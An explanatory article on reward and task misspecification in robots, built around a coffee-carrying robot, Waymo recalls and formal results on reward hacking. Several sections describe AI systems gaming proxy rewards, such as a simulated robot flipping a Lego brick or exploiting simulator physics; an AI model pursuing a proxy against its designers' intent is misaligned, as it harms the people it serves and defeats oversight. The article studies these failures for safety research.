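# Reward and task misspecification in robots that meet conditions their designers did not foresee

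## How a robot is given its task, and what misspecification means

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the task people want a robot to do and the task its designers gave it. Designers usually specify the task before the robot goes into use, as a formula that scores behaviour, a set of demonstrations or an instruction in words. They check it in the situations they think of, so a mismatch can stay hidden until the robot meets a situation that nobody checked.

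Suppose a household robot carries a mug of coffee across a room every morning, passing over a table to reach a person on the far side. Its designers score it for taking a short route, holding the mug upright and keeping hot coffee away from people. For months the table is empty and the robot goes straight across. Then one morning an open laptop is in the way. The robot detects a solid object, raises the mug enough to clear the screen, and carries the coffee over the keyboard.

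Roboticists have used versions of this scene for years. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), people pushed a real robot arm away from a laptop while the arm carried a cup. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) still uses the scene as a test, with a simulated arm. The workspace also holds an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker, all irrelevant to the task.

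### States, policies and rewards

Robot learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025), a survey of the field, presents this as the common basis for otherwise very different methods. At each moment the world is in some state, which for the coffee robot includes its joint angles and the positions of the mug, the person and the laptop. The robot takes an action, such as a command to its motors, and a transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. A trajectory is a sequence of states from start to finish. A policy is a rule that gives the robot an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, for every state. The reward function assigns a number to each state, and the best policy is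 the one with the highest expected total reward.

Nothing in this framework determines where the reward function comes from, as Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, point out. Somebody has to supply it, and a common form is a weighted sum. The designer chooses features, which are measurable aspects of a situation, and gives each one a weight:

r(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

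Here φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s, and w is the list of weights. Summing the features along a trajectory ξ gives φ(ξ), and the reward of the whole run is r(ξ) = w·φ(ξ). In Merker and colleagues' coffee task, the relevant features are the horizontal distances to the laptop and to the person, the height of the robot's hand above the table, and how upright the cup is.

An invented example shows how the weights affect a robot's choice of route. Suppose the straight route takes 10 steps, 3 of them above the laptop, while a detour takes 12 steps and avoids the laptop. The designers' reward subtracts 1 point per step and has no term for laptops, so the straight route scores −10 and the detour −12. The owner would have subtracted a further 4 points for each step above the laptop, which lowers the straight route's score to −22 and leaves the detour's at −12. Any penalty above two-thirds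 of a point for each of those steps makes the detour score higher. Multiplying every weight by ten would not change the route chosen by a robot that simply picks the one with the best score.

### How people convey the task

The most direct way to give a robot its task is to write the reward by hand, including both features and weights. Some handwritten rewards are very sparse. *Learning While Deploying* (2026), which trains one policy for many tasks on a fleet of robots, uses a reward of 1 when an episode ends in success and 0 otherwise. A coffee robot with that reward would earn 1 for delivering a mug by either route, unless the person or program that judges success also took laptops into account.

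A person can also show the robot what to do instead of specifying a reward. In imitation learning, the robot fits a policy to recorded demonstrations. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, trains a network to output the action the demonstrator took in each state. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) explains that copying requires no model of why the person acted as they did, but it reproduces the person's mistakes and generalizes poorly when the situations or the physics change. For example, a hundred demonstrations across an empty table don't show what people do when there is a laptop on it.

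Reward learning uses the same demonstrations to infer a reward. The robot searches for reward weights under which the demonstrated routes score well, then plans with those weights. Reward learning from demonstrations is usually called inverse reinforcement learning. A learned reward is more likely than a copied motion to carry over to a new table, but learning it requires an assumption about how people choose, and often a lot of data.

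Reward learning can draw on other behaviour too. A person can watch two trajectories and pick the better one, or take hold of the arm and push it. Losey and colleagues turned such pushes into a rule for updating the weights during the task. The robot works out the trajectory that the push implies, compares it with the one it had planned, and shifts the weights by the difference in features:

new w = old w + α(φ(corrected) − φ(planned))

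The step size α controls how far one push moves the weights. In the same invented example, let α be 0.1 and let the weight on steps above the laptop start at 0. One push onto the detour moves that weight to −0.3 and the weight on route length from −1 to −0.8, but the straight route still scores higher, at −8.9 against −9.6. After a second push, both weights are −0.6 and the detour scores higher, at −7.2 against −7.8. The pushes also changed the weight on route length, although the owner may have no opinion about it. Losey and colleagues therefore also tried a version that updates only the weight of the feature the push changed most.

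Ten people tested the basic method on a real arm in three household tasks, including the laptop task. They spent less time and effort correcting it than correcting an arm that gave way when pushed and then returned to its old plan. This is decent evidence that a push can convey a preference, but the conditions were favorable. The researchers had shown participants which path to aim for, and the robot already had a laptop feature whose weight was wrong. A robot without a laptop feature has no such weight to adjust.

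Finally, a robot can be given its task as a sentence. A vision-language-action model is a network that takes in camera images and a command and outputs movements. *Adapting Generalist Robot Policies with Semantic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard training method, which is again behavioural cloning, but with the command as an extra input. This method doesn't need a reward function. "Bring me the coffee" contains nothing about laptops, so how the robot behaves around them depends on what the training data happened to include.

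### People as noisily rational choosers

To treat a push or a demonstration as evidence, the robot needs a model of how people choose. It would be a mistake to assume that they always choose the best option, because a single clumsy demonstration would then rule out the true reward. The usual model makes better trajectories exponentially more likely:

P(ξ) = exp(β r(ξ)) / Σ exp(β r(ξ′))

The sum runs over all the options the person had. The number β measures how reliably the person chooses the best option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is very large they almost always choose the best. Researchers call such a person noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational, after the physicist whose formula for the energies of particles has the same form. By the owner's scoring, the detour is worth 10 points more than the straight route. If those are the only two options, under this model the owner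 has a 73% chance of choosing the detour at β = 0.1 and a more than 99% chance at β = 0.5.

The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer the reward from the person's choice. It scales the probability of each candidate set of weights in proportion to how likely that choice would be under those weights.

This formula covers many kinds of human behaviour. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that it needs only a set of options and a mapping from each option to something the robot does. In a comparison, the options are the two trajectories shown to the person. In a demonstration, they are all the trajectories the person could have demonstrated. Switching the robot off is a choice between leaving it running and pressing the off button, which maps to the trajectory so far followed by standing still. A written reward is a choice among the rewards the designer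 could have written, each mapped to the behaviour it would produce. Jeon and colleagues also justified the exponential form by showing that, of all the ways a person might choose while coming, on average, within a fixed distance of the best reward, it assumes the least about the person.

The inference relies on an assumption about which options the person was choosing among, which nobody observes, and a wrong guess can spoil the result. Using a single β also assumes that people attend to every feature equally well, so Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β and set it to zero for features that the simulated teacher neglects. The model is misspecified if the owner cares about something that none of the robot's features measures, and the owner's pushes will look erratic under it. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from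 Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, warn that a robot can then mistake a gap in its own set of possible rewards for slight noise in the person's input.

### What counts as misspecification

The intended reward is the scoring that the designer or user would endorse in every condition the robot might meet. Nobody writes it down in full, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) starts from the premise that it is too complex to codify exactly. The proxy reward is the one the robot has, whether a designer wrote it or the robot learned it. Misspecification is a difference between the proxy and intended reward, or between the stated and intended task, that changes which behaviour scores best in some condition. More exactly, in some condition, a behaviour that scores highest on the proxy does not score highest on the intended reward. A definition that counted every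 difference would be useless, because the two rewards almost always differ somewhere.

By this definition, the coffee robot's reward was misspecified before the robot was deployed. On an empty table the straight route scores highest under both rewards, so no amount of testing there could have revealed the difference. The laptop introduced a distribution shift, a difference between the situations seen in training and those met in deployment. A shift can be harmless, as with a new tablecloth, but it can also expose an existing error. The definition also covers ties. If any delivered mug earns a reward of 1, both routes are optimal, and the reward gives the robot no reason to choose the one the owner wants. The usual measure of a misspecification's severity is regret, the intended reward that the robot forgoes, which is 10 points in the invented example.

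*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2026), which is about training humanoid robots, extends the idea of a proxy beyond rewards to the performance threshold a policy must pass before it gets harder terrain, the scripts that evaluate the policy, and the recorded motions it has to track.

Robots also fail for reasons other than misspecification. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) uses the example of a robot that moves a mug to distinguish what the designer wants, what the designer implements and what the system then does. Misspecification is a mismatch between the first two. If a robot has the right goal but carries it out badly, the failure is one of skill. If it plans and moves well but misperceives the room, the failure is one of perception. In goal misgeneralization, which Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe in *Goal Misgeneralization*, a system competently pursues a wrong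 goal in new conditions even though its training specification was correct.

It matters whether a failure comes from incompetence or from a misspecified reward, because the two need different repairs. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that a better model of how the world responds to actions should help a system that is merely incompetent, but if the reward model is biased, the same improvement lets the system plan more competently towards the wrong goal. This suggests testing a robot that plans from a reward by imagining it with perfect sensors and control but the same reward. If it would still carry the coffee over the laptop, the reward is at fault.

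### Three versions of the coffee scene

The original scene is a plain case of misspecification because perfect sensors and control would not change what the robot does. The camera already locates the laptop correctly, and the arm follows its planned path to the millimetre.

Now suppose the designers have added a suitable penalty for passing over laptops. The robot detects the laptop and plans a detour, but its wrist lags on the turn, the mug tips, and coffee spills into the keyboard. This is a failure of skill that better control would have prevented. The owner could not tell from the wet keyboard alone whether the robot lacked skill or had the wrong reward, but could find out by checking the robot's log to see whether the planned route avoided the laptop.

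The third version keeps the penalty, but the object on the table is a tablet in a keyboard case. The detector, trained on pictures of laptops, returns "no laptop", and the robot carries the coffee over it. One can equally call this a perception error, because the camera software failed to flag something that coffee would ruin, or misspecification, because the only reward the robot can compute depends on that software. That reward gave a top score to a route the owner would have hated.

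Papers differ on whether errors in perception count as reward misspecification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a robot whose designer, Alice, trains it to recognize grass and dirt but doesn't think of lava. When the robot meets lava, its terrain classifier outputs a meaningless label, which produces an arbitrary reward, and the robot may drive in. They call this a misspecified reward because Alice specified the reward implicitly through her classifiers. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, list misspecification and sensory error as separate examples but model both with one function, which maps a state's true reward to the reward the robot observes. They prove that if this function could be anything, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst policy, because the robot cannot tell from observed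 rewards alone which ones are accurate.

People repairing the robot can distinguish a detector error from a misspecified reward by asking what the designers meant the feature to detect. If they meant any electronics that a spill would ruin, the detector misread the tablet, and more training images should fix it. If they meant only laptops, even a flawless detector would have returned zero for the tablet, and the reward lacks a term. Alice's lava is a case of misspecification, because even a perfect classifier of grass and dirt could not label it correctly. The tablet is harder to classify, because the robot's designers may never have considered which of the two meanings they intended.

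## Why a task specification cannot cover every deployment condition

The reason why tests on an empty table could not reveal the coffee robot's fault applies to other robots too. It rests on four premises:

1. Designers check a specification only in the conditions they have considered.
2. In those conditions, many different reward functions rank the robot's possible behaviours in the same order.
3. Open-ended deployment contains conditions in which those reward functions disagree.
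4. The robot acts on the reward function it has, even where that is not the intended one.

The intended reward is one of many that fit the tests, and passing them gives us no reason to think the robot has that one rather than another. So a robot can pass every test and still do something its owner would hate. It doesn't follow that this will happen often or be serious when it does.

In a smaller version of the coffee scene, the robot can take a direct path of length 2 or a detour of length 3, and its reward subtracts 1 point per unit of length. The reward may also include a laptop weight, w, which counts once for any path that passes over a laptop. The training rooms contain no laptops.

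| Condition | Direct path | Detour | Better path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training room, any value of w | −2 | −3 | Direct |
| Laptop on the direct path, w = 0 | −2 | −3 | Direct |
| Laptop on the direct path, w = −5 (intended) | −7 | −3 | Detour |

A robot with w = 0 takes the direct path in deployment. The owner scores that path at −7 and the path around the laptop at −3, so the robot's choice loses 4 points. Any w below −1 would have sent the robot around the laptop, but every value of w produces the same behaviour in training.

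Learning the reward from people doesn't remove the problem. If no path in the training room passes over a laptop, the weight w for passing over one has no effect on any path's reward, and under the Boltzmann model each demonstration is exactly as likely at w = 0 as at w = −5. Even a thousand demonstrations would leave the robot's beliefs about w unchanged, unless its starting beliefs tied w to another weight that the robot can learn about from the demonstrations.

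Even after deployment, someone who looked only at average scores would probably miss the error. If a laptop is in the way one morning in a hundred, the average loss from the error is 0.04 points per morning, compared with the 2 points that an ordinary delivery loses.

### The same problem in logic and in contracts

The difficulty is older than robot learning. In his 1980 paper *Circumscription*, John McCarthy looked back on his 1960 proposal for a program that would decide what to do by logical deduction. The program needed rules such as "a rowboat can be used to cross a river", and each rule needed qualifications. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and must fit each other. One can keep adding conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and somebody will still think of another. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

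McCarthy illustrated the problem with a puzzle in which six people must cross a river in a boat that seats two. A solver proposes walking to a bridge half a mile upstream, since nothing in the puzzle rules out a bridge. When told the intended solution, the solver objects that a sea monster might swallow the boat. McCarthy proposed a rule of conjecture by which a program assumes that the only things that can prevent the crossing are those whose existence follows from the facts at hand. If a new fact comes in, such as a leak in the boat, the program withdraws its conclusion. McCarthy warned that this assumption, which convention makes safe in a puzzle, is only a hypothesis at a real river.

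A reward function without a laptop term relies on a similar conjecture, that nothing outside its list of features matters. This is close enough to true in a test room, where the designers placed every object themselves. But McCarthy's program can change its plan when it is told of a leak, because it has a rule that boats work unless something is wrong with them. The coffee robot has no equivalent rule for its route, so it crosses the table whether or not it has detected the laptop. The robot also lacks a different kind of information, about which outcomes people want, while McCarthy's program lacks facts about whether an action will succeed.

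Economists and legal scholars know this problem from contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract between an employer and a worker. A complete contract would specify the worker's reward for every action in every state of the world, which is routinely impossible. Even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

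People who draft contracts cannot think of every contingency. They omit some that they do foresee because writing them down is not worth the effort, and others because no court could verify them at reasonable cost. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a counterpart in reward design for each of these reasons. The counterpart of an unverifiable term is something designers know is important but cannot get a robot to learn with any known technique. Designers may also leave a gap deliberately, planning to revise the reward after seeing the robot at work. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

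In an example from earlier work on AI accidents, a robot learns to move boxes across an empty room, and in deployment a vase of water appears in its path. The robot ignores the vase because its reward covers only boxes. A hired worker whose contract pays per box and doesn't mention vases will walk around it, because she expects that if she breaks it she may have to pay for it, lose her job, hear complaints or feel ashamed. A gap in a specification is harmless as long as something else fills it, as law and custom do for the worker's contract, but nothing fills the gap in the robot's reward.

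Adding a vase penalty to the reward would only partly fix the problem. If the boxes hold medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody cares about the vase, unless the patients hold it sacred and believe that breaking it will hurt their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use these variations to argue that robots will need some way to consult the norms around them, since a list of norms would be as incomplete as any contract. The variations also show that a specification can fail to cover a situation even when every object in it is familiar, because the right action in the same room with the same vase can depend on what is in the boxes.

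Strengthening the parts of a reward that designers got right can also worsen the effects of its gaps. Economists have studied jobs with several duties, only some of which an employer can measure. If the employer ties pay closely to the measurable duties, workers neglect the others, as when teachers whose pay depends on test scores spend their time on test preparation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expect the same of robots, because "get coffee" is several tasks, one of which is not hurting anybody in the break room. In the numerical example, suppose the designers did include a laptop weight but set it too low, at −2. The detour still scores higher, at −3 against −4 for the direct path. If the designers then triple the penalty on length to speed up deliveries, the direct path scores −8 and the detour −9, so the robot goes back to carrying coffee over the laptop.

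Agrawal (2022), in *The Task Specification Problem*, made the bolder claim that the primary obstacle to a general-purpose robot, such as a robot butler, is how people transfer their knowledge to it, ahead of both learning algorithms and hardware. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in the robotics workshop announcement *Robotic Tasks and How to Specify Them?*, still called task specification a key challenge. They asked how a robot butler could tell that it had made a cup of coffee, whether by comparing the result with a picture, tasting it, or asking someone. The four premises imply that specifications have gaps, but they don't establish a ranking as strong as Agrawal's, because clumsy hands or poor vision could still be the bigger obstacle in practice.

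### Broader and randomized training

The best objection to the first two premises is that designers don't have to imagine every room individually, and it is partly right. A simulator can generate thousands of rooms with random lighting, friction, furniture and clutter, so the robot may meet a laptop on a table even though nobody planned that scene.

Learning a reward function from demonstrations works for features that vary in training, provided that somebody demonstrates the right choices. Suppose the owner, whose laptop weight w is −5, gives demonstrations in rooms with a laptop and detours of various lengths. The owner takes a detour that is 4 units longer than the direct path, which places w below −4. When the detour is 6 units longer, the owner goes over the laptop, which places w above −6. Assuming the owner chose without error, two demonstrations have narrowed w to between −6 and −4.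 They distinguish between many reward functions that were equivalent in the empty room, but not between those that differ only on something that never varied, such as a tablet or a sleeping cat.

Randomization alone does not supply those choices, because it varies the conditions without changing the reward. If the simulator scatters laptops while the reward has w = 0, the direct path still scores −2 and the detour −3 in every room, so the robot learns to carry coffee over laptops of every size and colour. Varying the conditions can still improve the robot's skill and perception.

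Random rooms help with the specification only if someone notices what the robot does in them. *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment* (Bharadhwaj, 2021) outlines an audit in which people watch the robot under controlled variations of its tasks and surroundings, and mark each stretch of its behaviour as acceptable or not. One of the paper's examples is a robot that earns its reward for putting a cup of water in the right place, whether or not it spills water on nearby electronics. Bharadhwaj presents the audit as a starting point and concedes that people cannot supervise a robot's training for hours or days.

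Auditors might have to watch a robot in a very large number of rooms. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a room, such as whether it contains a laptop or whether the floor is wet, combine into 1,048,576 different rooms. An auditor who spent one minute on each, without stopping, would need about two years. Checking each fact separately would take only about twenty rooms, but it would miss cases where one fact changes the importance of another, as with the vase and the medical equipment. Auditors also need to be watching at the right moment. *Designing societally beneficial Reinforcement Learning (RL) systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) describes the common practice of adding a penalty for actions such as carrying a glass of water over sensitive equipment, and notes that designers have difficulty anticipating where on its route a robot will take the action that matters.

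A random generator also draws on a list of possibilities that somebody wrote. In 1980, McCarthy answered a related suggestion that bridges and sea monsters could be handled by giving them low probabilities. He replied that people settle on the normal reading of a situation before they consider such possibilities, so they usually have no space of outcomes in which a sea monster could have a probability. Similarly, a simulator whose object library has no laptops will never produce one, however many rooms it generates. Broad pretraining on images and text can extend the list well beyond what one design team would write. The first premise therefore holds in a weaker form. Designers can check conditions they never pictured individually, but only within a range determined by them or their data.

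### Restricting the robot to a declared domain

The third premise is false if deployment is not open-ended. An industrial arm in a locked cage handles only the parts its operators feed it, and if they have checked it on all of those parts, the argument does not apply to it. Developers can also declare limits for other robots. Bharadhwaj's audit ends with a specification sheet that lists how well the robot did on each task, so that users know where not to use it. Companies that run driverless taxis restrict them to approved roads and weather.

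This objection holds in narrow settings, and limiting where a dangerous machine operates may be the most sensible policy available. But a household coffee robot that would not enter any room with electronics would be of little use in most homes. The limits are also a specification, and designers can check them only in the conditions they have considered.

The robot also has to recognize the limits in order to keep to them. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, reported failures to do so to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In six events in April 2026, its cars did not recognize ramp-closure signs in Phoenix and drove past them into freeway construction zones. In May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction.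 Waymo said the May events may have happened because the software put too much priority on avoiding other freeway hazards, because it failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. The first would be misspecification. The second would be a perception error, which even a well-written rule against entering construction zones could not prevent, because the car would not know that the rule applied.

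Waymo restricted freeway driving, changed the software, and began to resume freeway service in late June. In November, California barred its cars from the state's freeways after further incidents in construction zones, and Waymo stopped using freeways across the country, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The restriction prevents the error, but it also keeps Waymo from providing a service it had wanted to offer.

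### A driverless car on a flooded road

The fourth premise, that a robot acts on the reward it has, describes a design choice. A robot could instead slow down, stop or ask a person when it detects anything unusual, and in inverse reward design it treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted. Such a robot must detect that something is unusual and then respond suitably. A Waymo car in Texas seems to have detected something unusual but failed to respond suitably.

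On 20 April 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The water carried it into Salado Creek in San Antonio, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, describing the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop when they detected a flooded lane that might be impassable on a higher-speed road.

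Misspecification explains the failure better than a missed detection does, because the car had detected the water. It slowed down, which is a reasonable response to a puddle, but it still drove into water that it could not cross. Waymo's engineers had evidently thought about floods, since the software could detect them, but they had not adequately covered impassable water on a faster road, a combination of two familiar conditions.

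The diagnosis is not certain, because Waymo left the field for the cause blank. It also did not disclose whether the slowing came from a handwritten rule, a reward function or a learned policy. The phrase "potentially untraversable" in its account suggests that the software may have registered the water without judging its depth. If the car would have stopped had it known the depth, perception contributed to the failure. But a good specification must also cover what to do when the depth is unclear. Suppose, hypothetically, that the penalty is 1 point for stopping and 100 points for losing the car. Driving on would then be worthwhile only if the chance of losing the car were below 1%.

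On the day of the accident, Waymo narrowed its cars' operating domain as a first repair. It used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude additional conditions with a raised risk of flooding on higher-speed roads. It was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report in May.

An earlier Waymo recall shows that an update to the robot, like a change in its surroundings, can expose an error. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid impeding priority vehicles, including school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this feature caused no trouble around stopped buses until an August 2025 software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights then calculated that they were in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on. Police issued 12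 citations, and no collisions occurred. The faulty prediction triggered the behaviour, but Waymo's repair also changed the cars' priorities, so that clearing the way no longer took priority over staying stopped for the bus.

Waymo had installed that repair in every affected car by 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after it (Engadget, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). Investigators are still trying to determine what caused the later incidents.

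## Errors in reward functions written by hand

Published reward functions are easier to diagnose than Waymo's undisclosed software, and their errors fall into four overlapping classes. First, a designer can leave out something people care about. Second, the designer can reward a proxy that tracks the goal only until a robot starts to optimize the proxy. Third, the designer can include the right considerations but weight them wrongly or measure them in too few places. Fourth, the reward can suit the robot and surroundings the designer imagined but not the real ones.

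### Omitted considerations and side effects

In the coffee scene, the ruined laptop is a side effect, a change to the surroundings that the robot causes while pursuing its goal and that its reward does not count. Omissions from the reward can also spoil the task itself. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) give the example of a driverless car that earns reward for progress towards its destination but none for the passenger's comfort, so it may learn to accelerate and brake harshly.

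It can be hard to tell whether a designer omitted a consideration or undervalued it. In the earlier example with two paths, a laptop weight of −0.5 sends the robot over the laptop, just as a missing laptop term does. But a designer can correct a weight by changing a number, while adding a missing term may require a new detector.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that under certain assumptions, omitting something a person cares about from a reward function leads to a much larger loss than incidental damage alone would cause. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point the robot can increase one only by reducing another. The robot's reward depends on only some of the attributes.

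Suppose the coffee robot's owner values speed and care equally and scores the robot by adding the two, but the robot's reward counts only speed. As in one of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's examples, the squares of speed and care cannot add up to more than 100.

| Speed (proxy reward) | Care | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

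As the robot gets faster, the intended reward rises to a peak of about 14.1, where speed and care are equal, and then falls below its starting value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its reward ends at its lowest possible value. If that value can be low enough, the person's welfare can fall below any given level. This stronger result requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. That can happen when each further gain in an attribute is worth less to the person or takes more resources.

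Both results assume that the robot optimizes its reward completely. They don't establish whether a robot that stops early does harm or how soon the decline begins. In the table, a robot that stopped at a speed of 8 would have left its owner better off.

Stopping early isn't necessarily safe either, because a wasteful robot could destroy a great deal of care for a tiny gain in speed. The only guaranteed protection against such a robot is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, for a robot that never wastes resources, small gains in the proxy are real gains as long as the proxy contains the attributes that currently matter most to the person. In the example, this means rewarding speed until it reaches about 7.1 and then stopping the robot. This works only if someone notices when speed reaches that point and the robot doesn't change the world faster than people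 can react.

The other remedy is to hold every unmentioned attribute constant. This works in the model because any gain in the proxy is then a gain in the intended reward. But a real robot would have to identify the unmentioned attributes, and even carrying a mug across a room would almost always change something.

### Reward hacking

A robot that earns reward only for finishing a task may succeed too rarely to learn anything. Designers therefore often add rewards for signs of progress, which is called reward shaping. This can lead to reward hacking, in which a robot raises its proxy reward at the expense of the intended one. In a 2020 post on what it calls specification gaming, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, describes a simulated robot that had to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. The robot earned a fixed bonus for grasping the red brick while the brick's underside was more than 3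 cm up. The designers evidently meant the robot to lift the brick, but turning it upside down also raised its underside and was easier to learn. Knox and colleagues dislike the usual names for such behaviour because the names imply that the robot is at fault, when it has correctly optimized a flawed reward.

DeepMind also describes a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, exploiting a flaw in the simulator's physics. This is reward hacking because the robot collected its reward without walking. However, the same reward might have worked under realistic physics, so one could equally blame the designer's mistaken assumptions about the robot's environment.

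*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy reward as hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the intended reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and a change of policy that raises the proxy can never lower the intended reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth 2 points together. Whether a proxy can safely ignore differences in value depends on their size. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that counts them equally is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the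 same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 points together, above cleaning the kitchen.

An unhackable proxy can still be misspecified. With the proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom, the robot gets the highest possible score while leaving the kitchen dirty.

The immunity also disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, on 6 days out of 10, while another cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on 5 days out of 10. The proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom ranks the first policy higher, with an average of 0.6 points a day against 0.5, but the owner ranks the second higher, with 1.5 against 0.6. Skalse and colleagues proved that when all random policies are allowed, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them scores every policy the same.

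The reason is easiest to see for a robot that can choose its policy at random at the start of a run. Suppose a pair of reward functions is unhackable, and take one policy that is best under both and another that is worst under both. Choosing between these two with different probabilities gives a range of mixtures from worst to best, and under each reward function, any other policy is exactly as good as some mixture in that range. If that mixture differs between the two reward functions, then a mixture between the two is better than the policy under one reward function and worse under the other. That would make the pair hackable, so each policy must be equal to the same mixture under both reward functions.

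The theorem applies to any task with finitely many states and actions, however the world responds to the robot. According to *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, considering only policies that score close to the top on the proxy doesn't help, but limiting the robot to a finite list of policies does. Every intended reward then has an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the intended reward and gives at least two of them different scores.

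The theorem concerns whether a bad pair of policies exists, but training might never move a robot from the better one to the worse one. A proxy for washing dishes is hackable if some policy solves climate change without washing any dishes, although no dishwashing robot would stumble on that policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They leave open how much harm limited optimization of a hackable proxy does. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the intended reward is hackable if the best policy under the proxy does worse on the intended reward than some reference policy. This definition also doesn't address a robot that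 stops before reaching the proxy's optimum.

### Wrong weights and narrow scope

Knox and colleagues checked the weights in published reward functions for driverless cars by comparing the scores for two outcomes. In one the car stays parked, and in the other it crashes halfway to its destination. Almost anyone would prefer the first, but of the nine reward functions for which they could estimate both scores, seven scored the crash higher. This can happen if the penalty for a crash is smaller than the reward for the first half of the trip.

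The remaining two failed a stricter test of how much crash risk a reward function allows. Suppose a reward function gives 100 points for completing a 10 km trip, 0 for staying parked and −100 for a crash halfway. Driving then scores higher than staying parked if the car completes more than one trip per crash, or crashes less than once every 15 km. For driving to score higher only when the car averages more than a million kilometres between crashes, the penalty would have to be about 10 million points. By this kind of calculation, even the strictest of the nine reward functions would score driving above staying parked for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17.

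One of the nine reward functions was for a racing game, where real-world safety is not a concern. Designers can also set a low crash penalty deliberately, since a car penalized heavily for every crash early in training may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a low penalty and raise it to its proper value as the driving improves.

Weights can be wrong even when each looks reasonable on its own. If a car's reward function subtracts one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs, it counts damage to the car twice. A reward can also measure the right thing over too small an area. If the coffee robot loses points for spills on the table but not on the floor, it can improve its score by spilling on the floor. The designer had thought of spills and only has to extend the area the robot checks, though one could also call this an omission of the floor.

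### What happens as the optimizer improves

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested how the harm from a faulty reward depends on the ability of the agent optimizing it. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for four simulated environments: highway traffic, a government's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They sorted the proxies into three classes. Misweighted proxies include the right considerations in the wrong proportions. Proxies with the wrong scope measure those considerations over too small an area or period. Proxies with ontological errors use a different measure for the same idea, such as average speed instead of average commuting time for congestion.

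The researchers varied capability mainly by changing the size of the agents' neural networks, by factors of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment. They also tried longer training, finer control over a car's acceleration, and more accurate observations. Five of the nine proxies led to a drop in the intended reward, and for four of those the drop was abrupt because the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

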